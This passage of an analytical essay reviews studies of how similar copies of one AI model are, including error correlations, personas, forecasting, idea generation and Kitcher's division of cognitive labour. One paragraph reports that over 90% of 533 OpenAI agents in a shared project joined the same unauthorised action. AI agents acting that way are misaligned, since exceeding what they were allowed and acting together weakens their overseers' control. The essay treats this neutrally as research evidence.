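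Copies could be more useful than a second guess from the same person, because they can read different documents before they answer. The casino's visitors all looked at the same container and rarely had new information when they guessed again. Van Dolder and van den Assem cite experiments in which people gained more from a second guess when they had to base it on different knowledge or assumptions, and a designer can require this of every copy. But differences in knowledge also make other people more valuable. The casino visitors' lasting biases came only from how they understood the task, what they saw and how good they were at geometry. Researchers also differ in what they have studied and experienced, so a second researcher may add more than a second casino visitor did.

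The noise in a person's guesses is also more or less fixed, whereas a developer can choose how random a model's sampling is. T is therefore a poor target, because a developer can raise it just by adding noise. If τ² is 2, σ² is 1 and there is no common error, a single answer has an average squared error of 3, the average of unlimited answers has 2, and T is 1.5. Doubling σ² raises T to 2, but it also raises the error of a single answer to 4 and leaves the error of the average at 2.

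## How different do AI copies become in experiments?

Copies of one model easily take on different styles when given different instructions, but they tend to come up with the same few ideas. Nobody seems to have measured how much different instructions or documents reduce the mistakes they share. Researchers have mostly looked for shared mistakes in separately trained models, and their studies of copies have mostly covered wording, opinions and behaviour.

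Separately trained models still give a useful reference point, because two copies with similar contexts probably share even more errors than these models do.

### One recipe, different seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) came close to comparing the AI equivalent of identical twins, training runs that differ only in their random seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began with the same pretrained weights, and only the starting weights of a small added layer and the order of the examples varied. The 100 models were therefore more like copies of one graduate who each took the same final course than like twins.

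On 9,815 sentence pairs of a familiar kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two models agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Models that agree are either both right or both wrong, which would happen on 73% of pairs if models with 84% accuracy made independent errors. The error correlation was therefore at least (0.931 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731), or 0.74. At that correlation, the 100 models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the official answers are arguably wrong, which would make accurate models appear to err together.

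The models differed far more on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that checks only which words appear will answer that it does. Accuracy on pairs like this one ranged from 0% to 66%. The models behaved fairly consistently in five of the test's six categories, but in the sixth, how heavily each model relied on the shortcut seems to have depended on chance.

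If a laboratory happens to run copies of the model that scores 0%, every copy will rely on the shortcut, and the laboratory won't be able to tell from the familiar test.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared runs that had different seeds from the very start of training. There were ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and all of them used the same large collection of English text. Within each size, the runs scored about equally well on multiple-choice tests, with two exceptions among the fifty. But they agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a κ of about 0.5. This κ works like error consistency, except that it compares the options the models chose. If four options are equally popular, chance alone produces 25% agreement, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs chose the same option 62.5% of the time.

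The separated twins who solved Raven puzzles showed a similar pattern, since they overlapped much less on individual puzzles than their similar IQs would suggest. But these models were very weak, and none did better than guessing on the harder tests. When a model assigns similar probabilities to several answers, a tiny difference in its weights can change which one it gives, so stronger models might agree more.

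### Do larger models agree more?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used half of the same runs to study how this likeness develops. They compared the probabilities that two runs gave to each possible next word, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

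Here p(w) and q(w) are the two runs' probabilities for the word w. The result is 0 if these probabilities are identical for every word. If one run gives "river" 80% and "stream" 20%, and the other gives the reverse, the result is 1.2 bits.

The runs became alike very early, when all they had learned was how common each word is. They then quickly grew apart as they began to use the context in different ways, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. After about 2,000 training steps, runs of all but the smallest models slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster in larger models.

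The runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They agreed much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they ended up further apart than before training. Many facts depend on names and technical terms, which are rare, so two runs that write equally fluent sentences might still differ in which facts they get right. Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test this directly.

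*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also suggests that runs become more alike as models get larger. It compares attention, the internal weighting that determines which parts of a text influence a model's output, across the same fifty runs. The agreement between one run and the average of the other nine of the same size rose from 0.78 for the smallest models to about 0.95 for the two largest sizes. Two individual runs would agree less, because averaging removes the peculiarities of each run. In a wider comparison of 67 models, agreement was 0.86 between one model and the average of the others, but 0.75 between two individual models.

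Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and models that attend to the same words can still give different answers. The error correlation between seeds also varies with the training and the test. For the two Qwen judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation was about half the figure for BERT.

### Do separately trained networks find the same law?

A research laboratory may care more about whether different runs arrive at the same theory than whether their answers match. Fu, Liu and Tegmark tested this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), using small networks that processed numbers instead of language. Each network received the position and velocity of a moving object, such as a pendulum, and had to predict its acceleration.

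The network learned a function, S, that assigns one number to each combination of position and velocity. It predicted the acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 expressions, most of which depend on how S slopes and curves. Physicists have two standard theories of this kind, and both predict the same motion. The Hamiltonian theory uses T + V, where T is the energy of motion and V is the stored energy, and the Lagrangian theory uses T − V.

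Fu and his colleagues trained 50 networks on each of four systems. The final weights varied greatly with the seed. But when the researchers reduced each network's 172 terms to their main shared pattern, they found that this pattern was strongly correlated between most pairs of networks, and concluded that two AI scientists do agree. The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the 172 terms add up to the predicted acceleration. If one pattern accounts for nearly all the variation in the terms, it will normally follow the prediction closely, so two accurate networks would match on it whatever theory they had learned.

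Another experiment, with 1,000 seeds, is more informative. Fu and colleagues fitted c₁T + c₂V to each network's S. They counted the theory as Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. After training on only an ideal spring or a pendulum, more than 90% of the networks had a Hamiltonian theory. As the researchers added harder systems, the networks shifted towards a Lagrangian one. The form of the data contributed to this shift, because the Lagrangian theory uses positions and velocities directly, while the Hamiltonian theory needs a special kind of momentum that the networks didn't receive.

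Some networks never learned a theory that fitted every system. One failed at the pendulum, another at gravity and a third at a spring that obeys Einstein's relativity, although each had fitted the earlier systems. The share of networks accurate at every stage fell as the number of systems grew.

In both this study and the BERT study, chance mattered most where more than one rule fit the training data. Comparing models from several training runs can reveal this ambiguity, because they will give different answers on new cases. Copies of a single model all start with the rule it happened to learn, so comparing them can't reveal the ambiguity.

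### Different models with overlapping training

Models from different companies are more like scientists in one training lineage, because their training overlaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two large public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

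| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The baseline in the last column is too low, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. For example, most people who miss the bat-and-ball question say 10 cents, even without shared training. To find out how much of the agreement comes from the models' shared origins, we would need the same figure for people who took the same test.

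Some of the agreement depends on origin. Two models with the same basic design chose the same wrong option about 8 percentage points more often in the HuggingFace collection. Coming from the same company added another 7 points there and 2 in Helm. Models from different companies can also be connected. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

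More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may be converging on the same misconceptions. Mistakes in the official answers could also contribute, since two models that give the right answer would both be marked wrong for the same answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test in a narrower field, found even more agreement. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but it could be identified only by marking the test. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a right answer that at least one model had given.

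Shared errors also distort the marks that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrates them, because it accepts every wrong answer it would have given itself. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Random ranking would have left about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, around 20% got no interview. Part of that increase is reasonable, because a weak application should do badly everywhere. But even with many models to choose from, rejected applicants had far fewer second chances than 20 independent readers would have given them.

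### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model estimated the probability of a "yes" on each of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on a question was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

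The models' training data may have included some outcomes, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation was still 0.78. He contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human forecasters, and describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

That comparison is misleading, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who say 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, even if they work independently. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, and two forecasters who know nothing choose probabilities independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses a variance of 0.04. Their errors then correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than the figure for the three models. The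 errors of people who answered the same 568 questions would probably also correlate at much more than 0.3, but Spiro didn't calculate this.

The 0.77 still means that averaging the three models would help little, but it doesn't show that they share a distinctive way of thinking. The direction of their errors is better evidence of a common mistake, since all three overestimated the chance of a "yes" (GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14). Their average would still be 11 points too high. The Metaculus community's forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model, so much of the models' error was avoidable.

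### Fifty answers to one prompt

None of these experiments compared copies, because the models all had different weights. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested copies that had identical contexts and differed only through sampling. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses to each. They converted each response into a list of numbers and compared the lists, much as researchers had compared the topics of scientists and their mentors.

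In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses was above 0.8. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those responses differ in subject as well as ideas, so they aren't a fair measure of how varied the answers could have been. When 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

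Sampling more randomly increased variety only a little. With settings designed to make responses more varied, 61% of comparisons still had a similarity above 0.8. Using a different model didn't add much variety either, since average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may share training data or be trained on each other's output, but the companies don't publish enough for anyone to check.

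People may also compare time to a river, but according to Kim and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that included people found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Similarity between responses doesn't fully show how many different ideas they contain. If 49 copies write about rivers and one compares time to a debt collector, the average similarity is high, but a laboratory that reads all 50 responses still gets the unusual idea. The measure also combines style with ideas, and it can't detect shared errors because these requests have no correct answer.

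### More than a thousand personas

Copies are most likely to behave alike when their contexts are identical. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave copies very different contexts. They wrote 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models play all of them. For each persona, the models completed a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 people.

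They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space. Coverage is the share of people with at least one persona close to them, where "close" depends on how near their human neighbours are. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways neighbouring points differ. The last column of this table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait, averaged over five traits.

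| Group | Coverage | Complexity | Gap between high and low personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

In personality research, a gap of 2 standard deviations between groups counts as huge. Most of the models therefore exaggerated the differences that their instructions named, and they understated the others. A highly extraverted persona gave exaggeratedly extraverted answers, but two extraverted personas with different histories answered too similarly. MiniMax-M2-Her avoided this exaggeration and gave varied answers, but nearly all of its answers were unlike those of real people.

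The models gained little coverage or complexity when Xiao and his colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100. Qwen3-32B's answers still fell into separate clusters when it played personas based on the 2,058 people's own profiles, while the people's answers spread out evenly. This comparison may be fairer than one with invented personas, because real people differ in ways that attribute lists don't specify.

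How much the personas' answers to the moral scenarios varied depended heavily on the model. The effective number of options used is 1 / Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing each option. It is 1 when all personas agree and 5 when they split evenly among the five options. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.2, and on 17 of the 131 scenarios all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer. CoSER-Llama-8B averaged 4.3, although its personas had varied the least of any model's on some of the personality measures. In every model, a persona's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the differences in moral answers.

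The self-introductions show how much of the variation in style came from the persona and how much from sampling. Xiao and colleagues measured seven features of the language and calculated an intra-class correlation, the statistic that twin researchers use. Here it measures how alike a persona's repeated attempts were, compared with attempts by the model's other personas. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, so in most models the persona accounted for less than half of the variation in these features. The rest was variation between attempts by the same persona.

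This study tested opinions and self-descriptions, so its results provide little evidence about whether the personas make the same mistakes. A thousand personas could agree about every moral scenario and still make different errors in chemistry, or they could disagree about the scenarios and make the same errors.

### Ten fans at a concert

Personas can still produce large differences in behaviour. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a Qwen model chat during a four-minute concert video. Each copy had the persona of a particular fan in one condition and only a different first name in the other. Each could read the recent chat and a short record of its own messages, and had about 32 chances to write.

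Without personas, the copies behaved almost identically. They wrote at nearly every opportunity, and the most and least talkative typically differed by one message. At one point, all ten posted "orbits assemble", which they had copied from an example in their instructions. The researchers had already made sampling more random in this condition to prevent such repetition. With personas, the most and least talkative typically differed by 23 messages, and the copies varied much more in message length and in their use of emojis and capital letters.

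Genetically identical mice and fish became different individuals in almost identical surroundings, but these ten copies didn't, at least within four minutes. Small random differences had little chance to build up because each copy's weights stayed fixed and all ten kept reading the same chat.

The personas didn't always work as intended. A newcomer told to "type rarely" wrote about 31 messages, while a fan whose persona spoke up only for her favourite singer wrote about 9. The 11 people who watched the video with both audiences found the audience with personas more natural, but felt no more connected to it. The study measured style and participation, but didn't test whether the copies had different ideas or made different mistakes.

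Agents can also take different roles and still make the same decision. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90% of the 533 active OpenAI agents in a shared project joined the same unauthorised action in July 2026, even though they had taken different roles. These agents communicated with each other and came from more than one model, so we can't infer from their agreement what separate copies of one model would have done.

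### One writer or many?

A model with no assigned persona tends to write in a consistent style, as one person would. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compared essays by 12 models, written from the same prompts on topics such as climate change and maths anxiety. Each model had its own recognisable habits across many texts, which they compare to an idiolect, one person's way of using language. Among the six newer models, the frequency of contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words.

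In an earlier study, Rudnicka used a statistical measure of writing style to compare texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts was at a distance of 0.92 from ChatGPT's full collection and 1.49 from Gemini's. For a tenth of Gemini's texts, the distances were 0.84 from its own collection and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Each model's texts clearly varied less among themselves than they differed from the other model's.

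People vary more in how they write. Rudnicka and Juzek cite a 2025 study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, who found that a person's text resembles a model's text more than it resembles another person's. A model could produce this result by always writing in an average human style, with none of people's variety, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that models write much like people. Suppose that human styles scatter around an average with variance σ². The average squared distance between two people is then 2σ², but between a person and the average it is only σ².

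Much of this sameness seems to come from how developers turn a language model into an assistant. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, usually in one consistent voice. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers:

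p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(speaker | conversation) × p(reply | speaker, conversation)

If the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many speakers remain possible and the replies vary widely. Instruction tuning makes one speaker, the assistant, much more likely than the others.

Kang and his colleagues compared seven models before and after instruction tuning. Each model wrote eight possible replies to each of 4,185 conversations from five collections, including Reddit discussions, people's chats with AI systems and conversations about practical tasks. The researchers compared these replies with what the people had said. Before tuning, the models' replies came closer to the human range of vocabulary, meanings and conversational moves, and the models predicted human replies about as well as their own. After tuning, they predicted their own replies very well and human replies much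 less well.

A laboratory could therefore get more variety from copies of a base model, but some replies would be poor, because base models sometimes go off topic. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by having a base model write several replies and a tuned model choose one without changing it. It is unclear whether the extra variety would help with research. A model that imitates many people well also imitates people who are wrong, and Kang and colleagues tested how closely the models matched human conversation, not whether they solved problems correctly.

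Their result may also partly explain the persona study's findings. All of that study's models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have limited how far personas could change them. Further training for role-play narrowed the range even more, reducing coverage of human personalities from 0.47 to 0.16 in a Llama model and from 0.64 to 0.38 in a Qwen model.

### Would different contexts reduce shared mistakes?

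A direct test would give copies of one model many questions with checkable answers. One group of copies would receive identical contexts, another would receive different personas, and a third would receive different documents. A group of different models would show the effect of different weights. The researchers would calculate the error correlation within each group and the accuracy of its combined answer.

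They would need the second figure because a persona, like more random sampling, can lower the error correlation just by making copies worse. Suppose that every copy of a model gets the same 20% of questions wrong, so the error correlation is 1. Now give each copy a persona that also makes it fail, at random, on a fifth of the questions it would have got right. Each copy is now wrong 36% of the time, and any two are wrong together 23.2% of the time. The error correlation is therefore

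(0.232 − 0.36²) / (0.36 × 0.64) = 0.44

Under the effective-number formula, many such copies would be equivalent to more than two independent judges, up from one. But a majority vote among them would still get about 80% of the questions right, the same as a single copy without personas.

A persona is useful only if it makes some copies answer correctly where the model usually fails. Some personas may do this, for example by leading a copy to check an assumption it would otherwise accept. Documents seem more promising because they can supply facts that the weights don't contain.

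## What follows for a research workforce made of copies?

A company that automates research could soon have far more copies at work than employees. Leading companies now employ thousands of people. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers.

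To show how much a larger research workforce could matter, Chan and his colleagues say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. But that cut would also remove nine in ten of the different minds in the field, and adding copies doesn't add different minds, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how much the millionth copy would contribute. Chan and his colleagues do list duplicated effort as one reason extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

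### A hundred Einsteins

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) calls the sameness of today's copies a severe limitation. Even if every copy of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

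The hundred Einsteins are copies of one adult, so twin correlations don't apply to them. The casino visitors are a closer comparison. Unlimited guesses from one visitor, combined, were at most as accurate as single guesses from two people. On that evidence, a hundred Einsteins would judge a question no better than one Einstein and one Bohr would.

Trammell expects the limitation to be temporary. Developers can alter an artificial network much more than anyone can alter a brain, so he thinks fine-tuning and continual learning (training that carries on while a model works) should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by fine-tuning one model on many different bodies of material and checking whether the resulting models' errors are as independent as people's. The hundred BERT models still made very similar errors on familiar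 questions after separate fine-tuning, but they all learned from the same examples.

A similar argument took place under the forum post *How large of an army could you make*, which estimated that in 2050 a developer could run about a million copies of a human-level AI, each at a hundred times human speed, on the computers that had trained it. A reader objected that each person learns from a tiny, unique part of what there is to learn, while copies have all learned from the same material. The reader argued that the copies would therefore think so alike that they would be no more creative than a single AI with more capacity.

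The reply was that a million copies of one person could still get a lot done. An AI trained on the writing of billions of people might also contain many ways of thinking. Copies with their own long-term memories could learn different things while working on different parts of a problem.

The objection assumes that people think differently because they learned different things. Research on scientists partly supports this, since students adopt their mentors' topics and probably their methods. But analysts with similar training also reach different results, for reasons nobody has identified. The objection also goes too far in treating extra copies as worthless for creativity, because sampling a model repeatedly sometimes produces a right answer even when its most common answer is wrong.

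The hidden variety in copies has been hard to bring out, at least with personas. Going from 50 personas to 1,100 added little to the range of answers. Giving copies separate memories looks more promising because memories can hold information that the weights lack, but experiments on copies have been too short to test what months of separate learning would do.

### Societies of copied people

The economist Robin Hanson considers a related case in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. An employer trains one em for a job and then copies it as often as the work requires. Each copy starts with the original's memories and mental habits, then has its own experiences.

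Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. In a passage quoted in *Hanson's Predictions*, a critical post by the economist Bryan Caplan, he calls an em's fellow copies "super-twins". He expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust families or identical twins. He assumes that copies with the same memories will be more alike than twins, who share only genes and perhaps a home. This assumption is reasonable, although no twin study can confirm it.

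Even so, Hanson expects teams to need more variety than one clan can supply. His teams combine people with different sources of information and styles of thinking, and about a thousand clans earn most of the wages. An employer can therefore choose from about a thousand original minds, while a laboratory that runs copies of one model has only one. Ems also keep learning for decades, so two members of a clan can diverge in ways that copies with fixed weights can't.

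Hanson expects most innovation among ems to consist of many small improvements made in practical work, as it does today. Caplan asks why this pattern wouldn't reverse if the innovators were so homogeneous. The pattern seems more likely to strengthen, because small improvements often depend on noticing something about a particular machine or customer, and copies in different jobs will notice different things. Sameness should hinder new theories more, because starting assumptions matter most there.

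In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Gwern uses twin research to imagine a world where people reproduce by cloning. Gwern contrasts these human clones, who are identical twins born at different times, with AIs copied in a computer. Gwern assumes that genes account for about 50% of the differences in a typical trait and the shared home for perhaps 20%. Clones would be alike in intelligence and personality but would disagree a good deal about politics and religion, which Gwern considers less heritable.

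The twin data suggest that clones would disagree about politics and that their personalities would differ about as much. In the Minnesota study, separated twins were about as alike in traditionalism and religiosity as in personality. On all of these, the gap between twins was still about 70% of the gap between strangers.

Gwern also simulates how much variety would remain after cloning a large population in which a trait has a standard deviation of 1 and a heritability of 50%. Among the clones, the standard deviation falls to 0.77, or to 0.88 if people near the average aren't cloned. But this fall seems to come from an error in the code, which sets the standard deviation among clones of the same person to 1 − √0.5, or 0.29. The usual genetic model requires √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71. With that correction, the overall standard deviation stays at 1, or rises to about 1.09 if people near the average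 aren't cloned.

So cloning one person reduces variety, but cloning many different people needn't. Even clones of one person would keep 71% of the ordinary spread in such a trait, because their upbringing and development would differ. A workforce made of one AI model also comes from a single original, but its copies don't have those differences.

Gwern also argues that clans would learn a lot about their own weaknesses, because whatever one member discovers about an illness or a way of learning probably holds for the rest. This point applies more strongly to AI. A laboratory that catches one copy making a certain kind of mistake can look for it in the work of all the others.

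### A thousand opinions and a thousand ideas

Suppose a laboratory asks 1,000 copies for their judgement on one question. If the copies' errors correlate at 0.75, the effective-number formula implies that the average of their judgements is only as accurate as the average of 1.33 independent ones. The extra copies are much more useful if the laboratory instead asks each for an idea and keeps the best.

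Score each idea for quality, on a scale where ideas from unrelated workers have a standard deviation of 1. As with errors, one part of the quality is common to all the copies and the rest is private to each. If quality correlates at ρ between copies, the common part has a variance of ρ and the private part has a variance of 1 − ρ. Only the private part differs within the group, so the ideas scatter around the group's mean with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ). The best of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the copies' ideas therefore lies above the group's mean by

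3.24 × √(1 − 0.75) = 1.62

The same factor, √(1 − r), reduces the gap between twins. Here it halves the advantage of picking the best idea, while averaging loses almost all of its advantage. The next table compares the two uses as the workforce grows.

| Workers | Best idea above the mean, independent workers | Best idea above the mean, copies at ρ = 0.75 | Independent workers with an equally good best idea | Effective number when averaging |
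|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | about 3 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | about 6 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | about 12 | 1.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | about 80 | 1.33 |

If the quality of copies' ideas has a correlation of 0.75, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 12 independent workers as a source of ideas, and adding more copies still helps, but slowly. The 0.75 is only an illustration. It happens to match the IQ correlation for identical twins raised apart, but nobody has measured the correlation for the quality of copies' ideas.

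The laboratory gets the full 1.62 only if it can tell which idea is best. The idea that a reviewer scores highest will be, on average, a × 1.62 above the mean, where a is the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the ideas' true quality. If one copy reviews the ideas and a is 0.5, the laboratory gains 0.81.

If a thousand reviewers are copies whose reviewing errors correlate at 0.75, averaging their scores raises *a* only to 0.55 and the gain to 0.90. A thousand reviewers with independent errors would raise *a* almost to 1 and the gain almost to 1.62.

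Even 0.90 may be too optimistic. The calculation assumes that reviewers are as likely to overrate a good idea as to underrate it. If the best idea contradicts something the weights lead every copy to believe, the copies will all underrate it, and they will reject it even if one of them happens to depart from the usual answer and propose it.

### When sameness costs little

Similarity among copies does the least harm when a laboratory can divide the work into separate pieces, such as by giving each of 1,000 copies a different paper to read. If each copy has a 5% chance of misreading its paper, the laboratory should expect about 50 misreadings whether or not the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

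Sameness also does less harm when a reliable test can replace the reviewers. If copies try 1,000 changes to a training program, timing each version can show which is fastest, whatever the copies believe. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work partly because it has many such clear measures of success. They note that progress in biology may depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world.

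Copies also have an advantage as colleagues. Trammell points out that new ones can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. But he argues that research can't be divided among workers without limit. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a second copy of the same blueprint adds nothing. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

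Such an experiment would also help with forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. Chan and his colleagues discuss r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three subfields of AI.

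The extra researchers in that history were mostly different people. Suppose that n copies achieve only as much as n^s different people would, and that better software helps only by letting more copies run. In the standard growth model, r is then multiplied by s, so an r of 1.2 falls below 1 if s is less than 0.83, and an r of 1.9 does so if s is less than 0.53. For perfectly divisible work, s is 1. For the 1,000 copies whose best idea matched that of 12 independent workers, s is about 0.36. This calculation overstates the problem, because better software also makes each copy smarter and faster, and the copies' similarity doesn't reduce those gains.

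Shared mistakes do the most harm in decisions that no quick test can settle, such as which of ten research programmes deserves the next five years, or whether a strange result is a discovery or an equipment fault. A laboratory usually makes such decisions before it divides up the work. If one copy draws up the list of research directions and leaves one out, a thousand other copies can explore everything on the list without ever trying the missing one.

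### Why a field should split its effort

Long before anyone could copy a researcher, philosophers of science studied what goes wrong when scientists all choose the same method. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) describes chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and never find the structure.

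Kitcher's reason for splitting the group is that a method needs only so many workers. In one version of his model, n workers succeed with method i with probability

p_i × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p_i is the most that the method can offer, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If at most one of the methods can succeed, the best number of workers to put on method 1, out of N, is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

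Suppose p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.01. With fewer than about 70 workers, everyone should use method 1. With 1,000, the formula puts 535 on method 1 and 465 on method 2, which gives an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if all 1,000 used method 1. A larger workforce, such as a company's million copies, therefore loses more when all its workers choose the same method.

Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that all the scientists evaluate the methods in the same way. This is unrealistic for people but close to the truth for copies with the same context. Ambition can keep his human scientists from all choosing the same method. If a prize goes to one of the people whose method works, some will move to the less popular method, where they would share their chance with fewer rivals. In the example, about two-thirds would settle on method 1, and the group's chance of success would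 still be about 89%.

A developer can divide copies among research methods by assigning them, so the division doesn't require a prize or disagreement among the copies. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control over the scientific workforce, and a developer with a thousand copies is nearly in that position. It can order 465 of them to build models even though all of them would prefer X-rays.

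Leaving copies to choose their own research directions could go badly, even with some randomness. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and 100 possible directions, and each copy picks the model's favourite 90% of the time. The other 99 directions then get about one copy each. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of workers. If that takes ten copies, only the favourite direction will make much progress. Kitcher suggests that human communities can overcome this when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the students along. A developer could achieve the same effect by assigning copies to directions in teams.

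But a developer has to know that a second method exists and have some idea of how promising it is. Kitcher also assumes that anyone can recognise the right answer once a method delivers it, which leaves out the problem of reviewers who share a blind spot. Both conditions are harder to meet in his example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to rule the theory out, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists developed it anyway. A developer could tell some copies to develop a theory that others reject, as du Toit did, but those copies would still judge the evidence using the same model weights as the copies opposing them.

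### How long differences should last

A field that has split its effort must also avoid giving up on a good idea too soon. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) models scientists who test whichever option currently looks best to them and learn from the results of those they communicate with. If early results are misleading, a well-connected community can abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

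Suppose a new treatment cures 55% of patients and the old one 50%, and researchers drop the new one if it cures fewer than five of the first ten patients. They will drop it 26% of the time. If everyone hears about the trial and follows its result, the whole field drops the treatment. If five groups each run their own trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five drop it is about 0.1%, but this requires more trials and the field takes longer to reach a consensus.

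Zollman uses research on stomach ulcers as his historical example. An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and the idea that bacteria cause ulcers recovered only in the 1980s, though philosophers dispute how well this history fits the model. Zollman found that disagreement can last long enough for a community to settle on the truth if scientists share less information or start with extreme beliefs. If they do both, the disagreement never ends and the community fails to settle on the truth. A later review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argues that many ways of improving teamwork succeed because they preserve different solutions for a while.

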